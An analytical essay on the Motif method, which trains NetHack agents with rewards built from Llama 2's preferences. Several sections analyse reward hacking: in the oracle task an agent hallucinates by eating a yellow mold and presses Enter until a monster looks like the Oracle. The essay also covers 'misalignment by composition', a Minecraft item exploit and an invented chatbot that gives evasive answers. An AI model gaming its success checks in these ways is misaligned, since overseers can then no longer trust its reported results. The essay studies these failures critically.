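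The remaining baseline was Motif without the language model, with every message given a value of 1. Presumably the reward was still divided by the episodic count, in which case the agent would get the most reward by producing as many different messages as possible, and kicking a kitten would be rewarded as much as killing a newt. Klissarov and colleagues found none of the additional baselines competitive with Motif. So the reward has to distinguish between messages as well as draw the agent's attention to them.

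That doesn't yet show that the distinctions have to come from a large language model. Zheng and colleagues tested a simplified form of ELLM that needed no annotation and no language model. They took ready-made word vectors, lists of numbers in which words with related meanings have similar values, and added up the vectors of all the words in a message. They did the same for the sentence in Motif's default prompt about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. The reward was the similarity between the two sums, divided by the cube of the count as in Motif.

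This crude reward matched Motif or came close to it across the tasks, which suggests that a rough sense of which messages relate to monsters, gold and stairs gives the agent much of what it needs early in NetHack. The method fails on more complicated goals. Zheng and colleagues gave it two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing and killing without collecting gold, and the two resulting agents behaved almost identically, because a sum of word vectors does not record which words a "never" applies to.

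Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) later found the opposite ranking in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, which tested four ways of getting a reward from a pretrained model on NetHack, Wordle, web tasks and simulated robotics. Motif-style comparisons did best and similarity of text vectors did worst, and the gap between methods was especially wide on NetHack. Their text encoder differed from Zheng and colleagues', and the count may also have contributed, since Zheng and colleagues' word-vector agents never succeeded on the sparse tasks without it.

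### How a substitute can beat the real reward

Training makes small improvements to an agent over two billion steps, and the reward affects which improvements it finds. The result is not the best possible score-maximising agent, which by definition no other agent could outscore.

An agent gains points soon after going down, both for reaching the new level and for collecting gold there. Klissarov and colleagues found that the score-trained agent hurried downwards and met monsters too strong for its character. To score more, it would have had to first spend longer on the upper levels gaining experience, but a half-learned version of this plan scores worse than hurrying. The following invented numbers illustrate the problem.

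| Behaviour | Game score | Motif's reward |
|---|---|---|
| hurries downstairs and dies | 600 | 10 |
| stays upstairs and fights badly | 400 | 14 |
| fights well, then goes down | 1,200 | 25 |

An agent trained on the score loses points as soon as it moves from the first behaviour towards the second, so training pushes it back. An agent trained on Motif's reward gains at every stage, because it is rewarded for messages about hitting a monster, killing it and opening a door, and it sees more of them the longer it lives. It ends up with the third behaviour and the higher score, although it was not rewarded for points.

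Klissarov and colleagues explain in their blog post that Motif's reward encouraged survival, and that the agent with both rewards used its ability to survive to score points. It didn't live as long as the agent with only Motif's reward, but it descended the dungeon with better fighting skills and collected more gold.

One experiment supports the same explanation. Klissarov and colleagues varied the weight of the game score in the sum while keeping Motif's weight at 0.1. The agent scored best when the two weights were about equal. Raising the game score's weight further lowered the agent's score until it was no better than that of an agent trained on the game score alone.

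Klissarov and colleagues' second explanation is that Motif rewards some events before they lead to anything good, which they call an anticipatory reward. "The door opens." and "You find a hidden passage." are among the highest-valued messages, although neither event earns anything by itself. An agent trained on the score has to learn over thousands of steps that doors tend to come before monsters and gold, whereas Motif rewards the agent as soon as it opens a door.

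In this respect the reward resembles a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can still expect from its present situation. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues use a known result to explain why that helps. Suppose $h(s)$ is a guess at the value of state $s$, and training replaces the reward $r$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ with

$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma,$$

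where $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary training. With a smaller $\lambda$, the agent relies more on the guess and looks less far ahead. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, rewards matter over roughly 1,000 steps, and $\lambda = 0.9$ cuts that to about 10. With a perfect guess, the agent loses nothing by being short-sighted, and the worst error in $h$ limits how far a poor guess can mislead it. Motif simply adds its reward and leaves $\gamma$ alone, so the formula is an analogy and not a description of the method.

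They also checked whether rewards from a language model's comparisons resemble value functions. In three domains, these rewards correlated more strongly with the value functions of agents late in training than with those of agents early in training, and more strongly than the environment's own reward did. In Wordle, where they could write a nearly optimal player by hand, the correlation was almost perfect. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the learned reward rose at the key and at the door, and an agent using it learned the task in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

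This makes the second explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it directly in NetHack. A direct test would keep the rewards for kills and remove those for doors and passages, or do the reverse. Klissarov and colleagues write only that anticipation "may explain" the strong performance. The survival explanation has better support because it matches what the agents did and what happened when the weights changed.

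### What the method can do without

On the score task, Motif performed similarly across a wide range of thresholds and count exponents, except at an exponent of zero. That setting removes the count, and agents trained with it fell into the loops described earlier.

However, the agent may need some memory of what has already happened, not specifically a count. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues removed the count, showed the language model pairs of short sequences of observations, and asked it to avoid repetitive ones. Agents performed about as well as with the count, but only when the language model judged new sequences during training. Performance collapsed when the judgments were collected in advance, and was equally bad when the reward model received only the current observation. Motif collects its judgments in advance and its reward model reads a single message, so it depends on the count.

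Klissarov and colleagues also tested how good and how diverse the recorded games have to be. They labelled every observation with the final score of its game. They lowered the quality of the data by discarding every pair with an observation from a game that scored above 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400 points. They lowered its diversity by removing both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring games, with more removed each time. They then retrained the reward model on the remaining pairs and used it, together with the game score, to train new agents.

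The second kind of cut removes pairs quickly because it keeps a pair only if both observations pass. The table shows approximately how many of the 500,000 pairs remain, assuming the two observations in a pair are independent.

| Cut from each end | Observations left | Pairs left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 405,000 | little or no loss |
| 15% | 70% | 245,000 | little or no loss |
| 25% | 50% | 125,000 | little or no loss |
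| 35% | 30% | 45,000 | collapse |

Limits on the score of the recorded games gave the same pattern. Performance hardly fell with a limit of 700 points, which left around 100,000 pairs, but collapsed with a limit of 400, which left a few tens of thousands. A language model's preferences over mediocre games were therefore enough to train an agent that played much better than the recorded players.

The cause of the collapse is less clear. The harshest cuts left data that was lower in quality or less diverse, but also much smaller, and Klissarov and colleagues report no run on an equally small random sample. According to their code page, 100,000 unselected pairs are sufficient, and the filtered datasets still worked at about that size. Lack of data alone could therefore explain the collapse.

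### How far the result goes

The claim that Motif beat the score reward without seeing the score is accurate only in a narrow sense. The agent never received points as a reward, but the default prompt named most of the things NetHack awards points for. The best evidence against this doubt comes from the zero-knowledge prompt, which contained none of these hints. With it, the agent still did well on the score task, though clearly less well than with the hints. This suggests that Llama 2 could produce useful preferences about play without the hints, which supplied part of the gain.

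The comparison also leaves out the play needed to make the recordings. Zheng and colleagues count this as an extra billion steps, but the ten seeds that Klissarov and colleagues describe would bring it to ten billion. Every later agent could reuse the same recordings, and the filtered datasets suggest that far less recorded play would have been enough. Still, training a single Motif agent from scratch, including making the recordings, takes more play than training the score-trained agent it beat.

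The results also cover only the early game. The staircase tasks end at level 4 of more than fifty, and Zheng and colleagues note that all these tasks take place in the very earliest part of NetHack, where an agent sees only a small fraction of the possible messages. The oracle task, whose goal lies somewhere between levels 5 and 9, could have tested Motif at greater depth, but the agent's success rate of about 30% came mostly from a shortcut that avoided the descent. No experiment shows that Motif's advantage would hold at deeper levels, where the reward model would have to score messages that rarely or never appeared in the recorded games.

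A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean an agent is closer to winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains its NetHack agents on the score but reports its main result using a separate measure of progress introduced with *BALROG*. *BALROG* appeared after Motif, so Motif's original results don't include that measure.

Every NetHack agent in the comparison and in Zheng and colleagues' rerun used the CDGPT5 network. According to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, CDGPT5 learns slowly because it often gets stuck exploring menus. A reward for opening doors and killing things might be especially useful to an agent with that problem. With the same mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, the best network in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* scored 29% more than CDGPT5. Nobody has shown whether a stronger agent would learn more from the game score alone and shrink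 Motif's lead.

Outside NetHack, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared rewards from a language model with rewards designed by people, using a different existing agent for each domain. The averages were 89.93 for the language model's rewards and 86.3 for the human-designed ones, although for the robotics tasks they had first trained the model further on about 100 captioned images. They describe the two as comparable and do not claim that language-model rewards are generally better.

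*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It rebuilt Motif with a different network for a different environment, and Motif failed. The paper attributes the failure to the annotator's lack of knowledge of the task and its incorrect assumption that the agent had to go to a particular place. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Motif depends on CDGPT5, and that question remains open in NetHack.

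## How the agents played, and in what sense it was human-like

Very different ways of playing can produce similar game scores, so Klissarov and colleagues also compared three agents on monsters killed, experience level, survival time, depth and gold. One agent was trained on the game score, one on Motif's reward alone, and one on both.

| Trained on | Fighting | Survival | Depth and gold |
|---|---|---|---|
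| game score | fewer kills, lower experience level | short | rushes down, taking the gold it finds on each new level |
| Motif's reward | more kills, higher experience level | longest | goes down more cautiously |
| both | fights better than the score agent | shorter than with Motif's reward alone | goes down, and collects more gold and points |

Characters gain experience levels by killing monsters, and higher levels make them stronger. The third agent still took risks to descend, but it was better prepared for the monsters it met deeper in the dungeon.

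Klissarov and colleagues describe the second agent as playing more like a person, though part of its behaviour has a simpler explanation. The default prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that kill monsters, which helps explain why an agent trained on its answers killed more of them. The episodic count probably contributed to the agent's caution, because it shrinks the reward for each further descent, whereas the game score keeps rising with each new level. The researchers tested other count exponents but reported only the effect on performance in the score task, so it isn't clear how much of the caution came from the count.

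Pierluca D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead authors, made the claim more strongly in a forum post, *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, writing that the agents went deeper only when it was safe. A NetHack player objected that "safe" is very relative in this game. Exploring a level before leaving it is sensible, but nobody can stay on the first level indefinitely, because the occasional goblin or lichen corpse is not enough food. A lead author agreed and offered a weaker version that fits the evidence better: Motif's agent does go down some levels, but less aggressively than the baseline, which tends to get surrounded by enemies and die.

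### Killing the pet

The agents differed most clearly in how they treated their pets. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time (± 0.63), compared with 33.4% (± 25.14) for the agent trained on Motif's reward alone.

These killings were rarely accidents. According to NetHackWiki's *Pet*, a character that walks into its pet usually swaps places with it. To kill the pet, an agent has to, for instance, kick it or confirm the attack when prompted. The score agent learned to do this because killing the pet earns points, and the agent misses out on a few points for every newt the pet kills.

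A character that kills its pet loses 15 points of alignment, which is its standing with its god, and one point of Luck, which affects many chance events in the game. Neither loss lowers the score directly. According to NetHackWiki, a player who cares about the pet can let it finish off weak monsters, so that it grows strong enough to survive deeper in the dungeon. This is the opposite of what the score agent learned. Küttler and colleagues also included a task in NLE that rewards the agent for reaching the stairs with its pet alongside.

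The ± 25.14 is too large to be luck from game to game. If every trained agent had the same one-in-three chance of killing its pet in each game, their rates over 100 games each would typically have differed from the average by only about 5 percentage points. Separate training runs therefore produced agents with very different habits. Some must have killed their pets rarely, and others in more than half of their games.

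Motif's reward still clearly reduced pet killing on average. With the ten runs that Klissarov and colleagues used in their main experiments, a spread of 25 points gives a standard error of about 8, while the gap between the two agents is 66 points. But someone who trained a single agent with this reward couldn't know in advance how that agent would treat its pet.

Motif's reward achieved this by mostly leaving out the incentive that led the score agent to attack pets. It didn't punish attacks, because the threshold had removed those penalties, and an agent with no incentive either way may still kill its pet sometimes. This could also explain why the runs differed so much, since nothing in the reward pushed them towards the same habit.

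Klissarov and colleagues give no pet-killing rate for the agent trained on both rewards, which had the highest score. That rate would be the most interesting one, because adding the game score brings back the incentive to kill. They found that a different prompt, which asked for combat, made attacking the pet attractive even without the score.

### The highest and lowest values

To see what the reward model had learned, Klissarov and colleagues ran it on messages it had not trained on and ranked them by the value it assigned. The table shows examples from the top and bottom of the ranking.

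| Message | Value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "You find a hidden passage." | high | the character discovered a new way on |
| "You collapse under your load." | low | the character was carrying too much |
| "With great effort you move the boulder." | high | the character pushed an obstacle along |
| "Unknown command 'M'." | low | the agent pressed a useless key |
| "The black naga hatchling bites!" | high | a monster hurt the character |
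| "It hits!" | low | an unseen monster hurt the character |
| "It's a wall." | high | the character walked into a wall |
| "You swap places with your kitten." | low | the character walked past its pet |

The first four rows make sense, as do many other messages in the ranking. Opening doors, killing weak monsters and reaching experience level 3 were all near the top. The other four rows are harder to defend. Walking into a wall earned a reward even though it achieves nothing, while swapping places with a kitten, which is harmless, did not.

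Both attack messages mean that a monster has just hurt the character, yet they are at opposite ends of the ranking. NetHack uses "it" when the character can't see the creature, and several other low-ranked messages do the same, such as "It yowls." and "You miss it." Llama 2 may have ranked these messages low because they were vague, not because the events were bad. A message that names the monster at least suggests a fight the character might win.

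Llama 2's preference for longer messages doesn't explain the extremes on its own. "It's a wall." is one of the shortest messages in either list. The longest is a guard's warning that ends with a spanking, and it ranks near the bottom. A preference for specific messages would produce some of the same bias towards length, since specific messages are often longer.

Some high rewards were for events that the agent had little control over. The message "You hear the footsteps of a guard on patrol" describes a background sound that occurs by chance. Another highly ranked message is the prompt to eat a sewer rat corpse. The agent gets the reward when the prompt appears, whatever it answers, and the message doesn't show whether the corpse is still safe to eat.

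The threshold and the count limit the damage from these mistakes. The agent gets no penalty for swapping places with the kitten, though it also gets none for collapsing under a heavy load, and it earns the full reward for walking into a wall only once per game. Mistakes in the ranking therefore do little harm, as long as they do not involve many differently worded messages.

### Rewards for what is likely to come next

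Many of the sensible high values are anticipatory rewards, like the one for opening a door. Klissarov and colleagues cite 2006 work by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, who observed that people teaching a learning program also tended to give rewards in advance.

Motif encourages this by asking Llama 2 which message is more likely to mean progress towards the goal, so Llama 2 can prefer a message for what it might lead to. The pairs also come from any point in a game. If Llama 2 had judged only how games ended, it would have had little chance to express a preference about doors. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compare this to the difference between grading each step of a solution and grading only the final answer.

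A novelty bonus leaves more of the credit assignment to the agent. It rewards the agent for reaching an unfamiliar room, and the agent must learn that opening the door made this possible.

Such a reward resembles a value function, which for a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big],$$

the total reward that an agent following $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards.

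But paying an agent for being in a promising situation can change what it is best for the agent to do. Klissarov and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which gives a safe way to add such hints. If $\Phi(s)$ is a guess at how promising a state is, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ should be

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent then receives a positive reward when its prospects improve and a negative reward when they get worse. If an open door is worth 1 and a closed door 0, then, ignoring discounting, opening the door gives a reward of 1 and closing it gives −1, so repeatedly opening and closing it gives no net reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policy is optimal.

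Motif doesn't use this form. It gives a reward for the message about the door opening and subtracts nothing when the door closes, so it needs the count to prevent loops. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy with the highest total reward is still the best one for the task.

Motif's reward model also differs from a value function in that it stays fixed while the agent improves. A value function depends on the agent's policy, so an open door is worth more to an agent that can beat whatever is behind it. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that this kind of guess about value becomes outdated unless it is updated with data from the current agent, and they give Motif as an example of a method that doesn't update it.

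The likeness also depends on what the language model knows. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found that the model's preferences matched the optimal value function almost perfectly. When they changed the meaning of the colours that tell the player which letters are right, the two correlated very poorly. NetHack's rules are unusual too, but many players have written about them.

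### Human-like compared with whom?

The abstract of *Motif* states that the method "mostly generates intuitive human-aligned behaviors". Elsewhere, the paper compares the agents with human gameplay, a player's behaviour and human intuition. These standards differ, because people regularly play in ways that other players would call foolish, and an agent could follow sound intuitions without playing like a human.

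The evidence consists of behavioural statistics, pet-killing rates and message rankings, which Klissarov and colleagues judged against their own sense of reasonable play. For example, they write that most humans would not kill the pet unless the game forced them to. That is very plausible, but they don't report how often humans kill the pet.

The Motif researchers could have compared how deep their agents and human players went, and what killed them, without collecting new human data. *Dungeons and Data* released recordings of about 1.5 million games by 48,454 human players in 2022, and the Motif paper cites it as an example of data without actions or rewards. The release included each game's score, greatest depth and cause of death, as well as a new version of NLE that logs the same information for agents' games. The recordings also include what was on the screen, so the researchers could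 have searched them for dead pets.

Such a comparison would have raised the question of which humans to use. The median human game in *Dungeons and Data* lasted 3,766 turns and scored 836 points, but a small number of very successful games raised the average score to 127,218. CDGPT5, trained on the game score, averages roughly 700 to 1,000 points, which is already close to the human median, though the comparison is rough because the human games cover many kinds of character and players of mixed ability. An agent that fights patiently before descending may be closer to how a good player starts a game than to how most recorded games went. *Dungeons and Data* also notes that some people play NetHack for fun or discovery rather than to win.

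Later work does use human games for comparison, but only to measure how far an agent progresses. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* measures "human-like game progress" with the metric from *BALROG*, which takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level an agent reaches and uses records of human games to estimate how often players who got that far went on to win. The metric ignores how the agent got there, so an agent that rushes down the stairs gets credit for its deepest level even if it dies on arrival.

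## The agent that hallucinated its goal in the oracle task

The oracle task was the hardest one that Klissarov and colleagues tried, and at first it looked like Motif's biggest success. The agent trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of its games. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never found the Oracle, and earlier methods had made progress only by learning from human demonstrations. But when the researchers watched the successful games, they saw that the agent almost never went past the first level of the dungeon, even though the Oracle lives on level five or deeper.

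### What the task checks

In *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, D'Oro explains that NLE counts the task as solved if the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's. On screen that symbol is an "@", which NetHack also uses for about 80 other creatures. A NetHack player pointed out in the comments that if any "@" counted, the agent could stand next to a shopkeeper on level 2 or 3. One of Motif's lead authors checked the task's implementation and replied that the check is specific to the Oracle. NLE can distinguish the Oracle because its map uses a separate number for each kind of creature, even when two look the same on screen.

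The check still depends on what the map displays, which can be wrong in NetHack. While a character is hallucinating, the game shows each monster as a randomly chosen creature and keeps changing the choice, though the monster itself stays the same. If a newt next to the agent is briefly displayed as the Oracle, the task counts as solved.

### From a yellow mold to the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues describe the agent's strategy roughly as follows:

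1. The agent stays on the first level, running in circles and surviving for thousands of turns, until it encounters a yellow mold.
2. It kills the mold.
3. It immediately eats the corpse, which makes the character hallucinate.
4. It finds another monster and stays close to it without attacking, although it would normally fight.
5. The monster's appearance keeps changing. If it turns into the Oracle, NLE pays the reward and the game ends.

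NetHack Wiki's *Yellow mold* lists the monster as quite rare, and it never moves, so the agent first has to come across one. Its passive attack can stun a character who hits it. Eating the corpse causes 200 turns of hallucination, according to NetHack Wiki.

Klissarov and colleagues write that the agent learned "to dream of the goal state, instead of actually going there". There is no evidence that the agent fooled itself, though the phrase suggests it did. Training made certain actions more likely because a reward followed them. The agent didn't have to distinguish a real Oracle from a false one, since both earned the same reward.

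### The Enter key

The NetHack player who commented on the forum post doubted that the last two steps could work. The game has about 385 types of monster, so a hallucinated monster has about a 1 in 385 chance of looking like the Oracle each time its appearance changes. After $n$ changes, the chance that the Oracle has appeared at least once is

$$1-\left(\frac{384}{385}\right)^{n}.$$

| Changes of appearance | Chance that the Oracle has appeared |
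|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 137 | 30% |
| 200 | 41% |
| 500 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 93% |

If a monster's appearance changes once per turn, the agent would have to spend 137 turns next to one for a 30% chance of success. The player thought that a beginning character couldn't survive this unless the monster was its pet, and pets move faster than the character and wander off. The objection is stronger than the player made it, because the 30% is the success rate over all games, including those in which the agent never found a yellow mold or died first. The chance after eating one must have been higher.

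The lead author agreed that the agent could not survive that many turns beside a monster without fighting back, then re-examined its behaviour and reported in the comments that it was pressing Enter. In NetHack this key changes the hallucinated appearances without any game time passing, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. The agent can stand next to the monster and press Enter until it looks like the Oracle.

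This corrects the paper, which says the agent had to avoid all aggression and hope to survive the encounter. The original forum post gave the same account. Because turns had stopped passing, the agent didn't have to endure anything at this stage, and the 200-turn limit on hallucination hardly mattered. With enough presses, success is almost certain, so the remaining failures probably came mostly from earlier in the game, when the agent found no mold or died before it could use one, although the researchers give no breakdown.

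The correction also makes the strategy look less sophisticated. Waiting calmly beside a hostile monster would be a striking skill for an agent whose other reward encourages fighting, but pressing one key repeatedly is much easier to learn. The exploit worked because the success check relied on the displayed map, and the agent could press a key that changed the display without using a game turn.

### How training could arrive at this

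One reader of the forum post asked whether the language model had suggested the strategy. Another, who had talked to the author, said it had not. The agent found the strategy through reinforcement learning. Llama 2 had finished its comparisons before this agent existed, and neither its instructions nor the messages mentioned NLE's success check.

Motif's reward probably helped with the first half, though. Besides kills, the messages with the highest rewards included two prompts about whether to eat a corpse, one of a sewer rat and one of a rothe. The messages for killing a yellow mold and eating its corpse are spelled almost the same as these, so they would probably have earned similar rewards. An agent that lives long and often stands over a corpse with that prompt on the screen will eventually eat a yellow mold.

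Hallucination also occurred in the games that Klissarov and colleagues recorded to train the reward model. One of the lowest-valued messages was "Everything looks SO boring now.", which NetHack prints when hallucination wears off. So even the agents trained on the game score sometimes hallucinated, although they had nothing to gain from it.

The last step could then have happened by accident. A monster next to the agent has a 3% chance of looking like the Oracle at least once in ten changes of appearance, and an agent that is still trying out keys will sometimes press Enter. Two billion training steps, at a few thousand per game, amount to several hundred thousand games, so even a rare accident would recur many times. After weighting, each success gave as much reward as 5,000 new messages with a normalised value of 1. Klissarov and colleagues explain on their code page that they chose the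 high weight to push the agent towards the goal, but it would have reinforced a false Oracle as strongly as a real one.

This account is a reconstruction, because the researchers didn't publish a history of how the behaviour developed. Hallucination may also have increased Motif's own reward. According to the NetHack Wiki, hallucination replaces some standard messages with more humorous ones and changes the names of monsters in messages. Because the episodic count goes by exact wording, hitting the same monster under five false names could earn the full reward five times. Nobody has measured whether this mattered. It can't explain the final step, since attacking the monster would have produced more of these messages than leaving it alone.

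### When hallucinated Oracles do not count

Klissarov and colleagues then changed the success check so that the agent succeeds only if it stands by the Oracle while not hallucinating. They called this version oracle-sober and trained agents on it again with the same two rewards.

Motif still solved the task, but less often than before. The researchers call the performance satisfactory and show it as a learning curve, without giving a number in the text. They suggest, but did not test, that a better prompt could improve it. Two branches lead down through NetHack's dungeon and the Oracle is in only one of them, so the prompt could tell the annotator to prefer that branch.

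The Motif paper's abstract states that the method makes progress on tasks where no progress had been made without demonstrations. The 30% on the oracle task is poor evidence of this because it measures something other than finding the Oracle. The sober version is much better evidence, because agents with Motif's reward could sometimes do what the task's designers intended. An agent trained on the original task with a reworded prompt could do so too.

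The forum post states that an agent trained on Motif's reward alone never finds the Oracle, but "almost never" would be safer. In the sober version of the task, such agents did slightly better than the baselines, so at least a few of them must have found her.

The control also suggests why training settled on hallucination. The agent could earn the reward from either the real Oracle or a false one, and the false one was more reliable because the agent could die at many points on the long way down to the real one. Hallucinating was therefore the better policy for maximising the reward that the researchers had written.

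### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues see a more general problem here, which they call misalignment by composition. They define it as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour when optimised alone. They argue for this by comparing three agents.

| Trained on | Behaviour on the oracle task | Their assessment |
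|---|---|---|
| task's reward | learns nothing and never finds the Oracle | aligned, but incompetent |
| Motif's reward | fights, explores and goes down cautiously | aligned and competent |
| both | stays on the first level and hallucinates | misaligned |

According to the forum post, two rewards that are harmless separately can be harmful together if one gives the agent new capabilities that it can use to exploit the other. Klissarov and colleagues add in their blog post that the same thing could happen where alignment matters more than in a game, for instance in chat agents, which developers often train on several rewards that may conflict.

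The weak point is the first row of the table. Calling the agent trained on the task's reward "aligned" is generous, since it never received the reward and so had nothing to learn from. Its behaviour is evidence of how hard the reward is to find, but shows almost nothing about what the reward encourages. Because the agent never came close to maximising the reward, the oracle task may not meet the paper's own definition, which refers to rewards "optimized individually".

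A reward can be flawed before any agent is able to exploit it. NLE's success check would have accepted a hallucinated Oracle from any agent, whatever other rewards that agent received. A very capable agent trained on the task's reward alone would have had the same two routes to 50 points and the same reasons to prefer the easier one. On this reading, the flaw lies wholly in the success check, and Motif's reward made the agent able to exploit it.

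Unlike in this case, sometimes the combination of rewards does cause the problem. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on one reward for detail and another for caution. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Behaviour | Reward for detail | Reward for caution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| full answer with a short warning | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| plain refusal | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| long answer that buries the useful part | 7 | 8 | 15 |

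A chatbot that maximises detail gives the full answer, and one that maximises caution refuses openly. Both are tolerable. Maximising the sum of the two rewards produces a long, evasive answer that neither would have produced alone. More capability doesn't change this, because the evasive answer ranks second under each reward and first only under their sum. In the oracle task, by contrast, the bad behaviour already maximises one of the two rewards.

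The sober version of the task supports the simpler reading. Klissarov and colleagues still added the two rewards but repaired the success check, and the agents could no longer benefit from hallucinating. If adding the rewards had caused the problem, changing the check should not have been enough to remove it.

A more direct test would be to take an agent that has already learned to survive from Motif's reward and continue training it on the task's reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate, its competence would be enough to explain the behavior, without the sum of the two rewards. Another option is to replace Motif's reward with the game score, which also teaches an agent to fight. Klissarov and colleagues report neither experiment.

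The paper's view still has some support. Motif's reward did more than make the agent generally competent, since it probably also rewarded killing the mold and reaching the prompt to eat it. The reworded prompt is stronger evidence, because it changed only the annotator's preferences, and the resulting agent went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle under the same flawed check. So the check made the exploit possible, but the details of Motif's reward determined whether the agent learned it. Combining the rewards therefore had a real effect, although this is a weaker claim than the one in the definition.

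Since the flaw was in the check all along, the concept is mainly useful as a warning about how people test rewards. A developer who trains an agent on each reward separately and sees nothing wrong may conclude that both are safe. For the task's reward, that test would have been worthless, because the agent was too weak to exploit the flaw. A reward has passed such a test only if the agent was good enough to earn it. A developer who later makes the agent more capable has to check the old rewards again, even those that haven't changed. The added capability might come from a second reward, but it could also come from longer training or a better learning algorithm, so "composition" is a slightly misleading name for the danger.

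Testing rewards one at a time is more informative for chat agents than it was in NetHack, because a language model is usually capable enough to earn each of its rewards from the start. Such tests would still not detect the kind of failure in the invented example, and the oracle task gives no evidence about how common those failures are.

### How later work describes the case

The forum post, published on 27 October 2023, calls the behaviour wireheading, a term for when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The paper calls it reward hacking, a broader term for any exploitation of a badly specified reward. Both names fit, because the agent used the game's own rules to corrupt the display on which the success check depended, without changing NLE's code.

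The fullest retelling is by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. It gives the success rate as 40% instead of 30%, and places the Oracle on levels 4 to 9, whereas Küttler and colleagues give levels 5 to 9. The collection lists the account as new, not taken from the public record, so the 40% may have come from the Motif researchers, but it doesn't explain the difference from 30%. The 30% figure is safer because the paper and the forum post both give it, and the paper plots it over ten training runs.

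Dharna and colleagues don't mention the Enter key, and write that hallucinated monsters change at every timestep. They also don't mention misalignment by composition, and treat the behavior as a familiar kind of reward hack by an unusually competent agent. They repeat the Motif researchers' speculation that the language model's reward made the search for good policies more powerful. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding the loophole. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of such loopholes, because a more capable search may find one that earlier methods missed. This explanation is close to the simpler reading above and doesn't depend on there being two rewards.

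Another case in the collection shows that more competence can also make an agent less likely to use a hack. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft by first imitating human videos and then learning from rewards for obtaining items. The agent discovered that if it clicked on an item in the recipe book and quickly closed the inventory, the item appeared there without being crafted. The reward function counted this as obtaining the item. But a fake crafting table can't be used to make a pickaxe, so the trick blocked all the larger rewards later on. A version of the agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, and was therefore better at basic crafting, did not get stuck using the trick.

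In the oracle task, the game ends as soon as the check succeeds, so the agent loses no later reward by finding a hallucinated Oracle instead of the real one. If the task had then required the agent to do something with the Oracle, such as buy advice from her, a hallucinated one would have been useless. Making the agent more competent might then have weakened the hack, as it did in Minecraft. In the current task, greater competence mostly improves the agent's chance of surviving until a yellow mold turns up.

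Researchers kept using the task after the loophole became known. Zheng and colleagues mention that earlier work had found a way to hack it, and include it in their experiments for completeness. Success rates on the original version are hard to interpret without watching the games, since a higher rate may only mean that the agent has become better at hallucinating. The sober version avoids this problem, and Klissarov and colleagues released it as a separate environment with their code.

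## How the prompt and the annotating model changed what agents did

Repairing the success check made it pointless for agents to hallucinate the Oracle. Rewording the instructions to Llama 2 also ended the behaviour, although Llama 2 had no contact with the agent and no information about the check. In each of four experiments, Klissarov and colleagues changed either the prompt or the size of the model that annotated the pairs of messages, to see how this affected what agents did.

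### Taking the hints away

Klissarov and colleagues made the zero-knowledge prompt by deleting only the sentence of hints about monsters, gold and stairs from the default prompt. They trained agents on the reward from each prompt, without the game score as a reward, and compared the agents' game scores.

The name "zero-knowledge" is a slight exaggeration, because the remaining text still named NetHack and required Llama 2 to state the game's goal and judge progress towards it. But Llama 2 had to infer the goal and which events served it. The agents still scored well. Adding the hints back improved the score significantly, though the paper shows the difference only in a plot.

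Llama 2's printed answers suggest that the hints in the default prompt changed how it described NetHack's goal. When the researchers simply asked what it knew about the game, it said the goal was to retrieve the Amulet of Yendor and that the player must "fight or evade monsters" on the way. In its answers to the default prompt, the goal was to descend through the dungeon, collecting treasure and killing monsters, until the player reaches the Amulet. Those answers included all three hinted activities but did not mention evading monsters. This comparison is only suggestive, because the plain question was not the zero-knowledge prompt.

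Klissarov and colleagues present the hint sentence as a quick way for a user to add knowledge about the game. With it, the researchers also told Llama 2 what they would measure. Winning NetHack and scoring points are different aims, so an agent trained on perfect judgments of progress towards the Amulet might still get a mediocre score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving Llama 2 the right target rather than from improving its judgment of play.

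### Asking for gold, stairs or fights

For the steering experiment, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the hints with a different sentence. They wrote three versions of it and compared each resulting agent with the zero-knowledge agent, averaging over five training runs.

| Agent | Llama 2 should prefer agents that | but never agents that | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
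| Gold Collector | get as much gold as possible | score in other ways, such as fighting, or go down | gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | go down as far as possible | pursue the score, for instance by fighting, or collect any gold | dungeon level reached | +17% | 9% to 26% |
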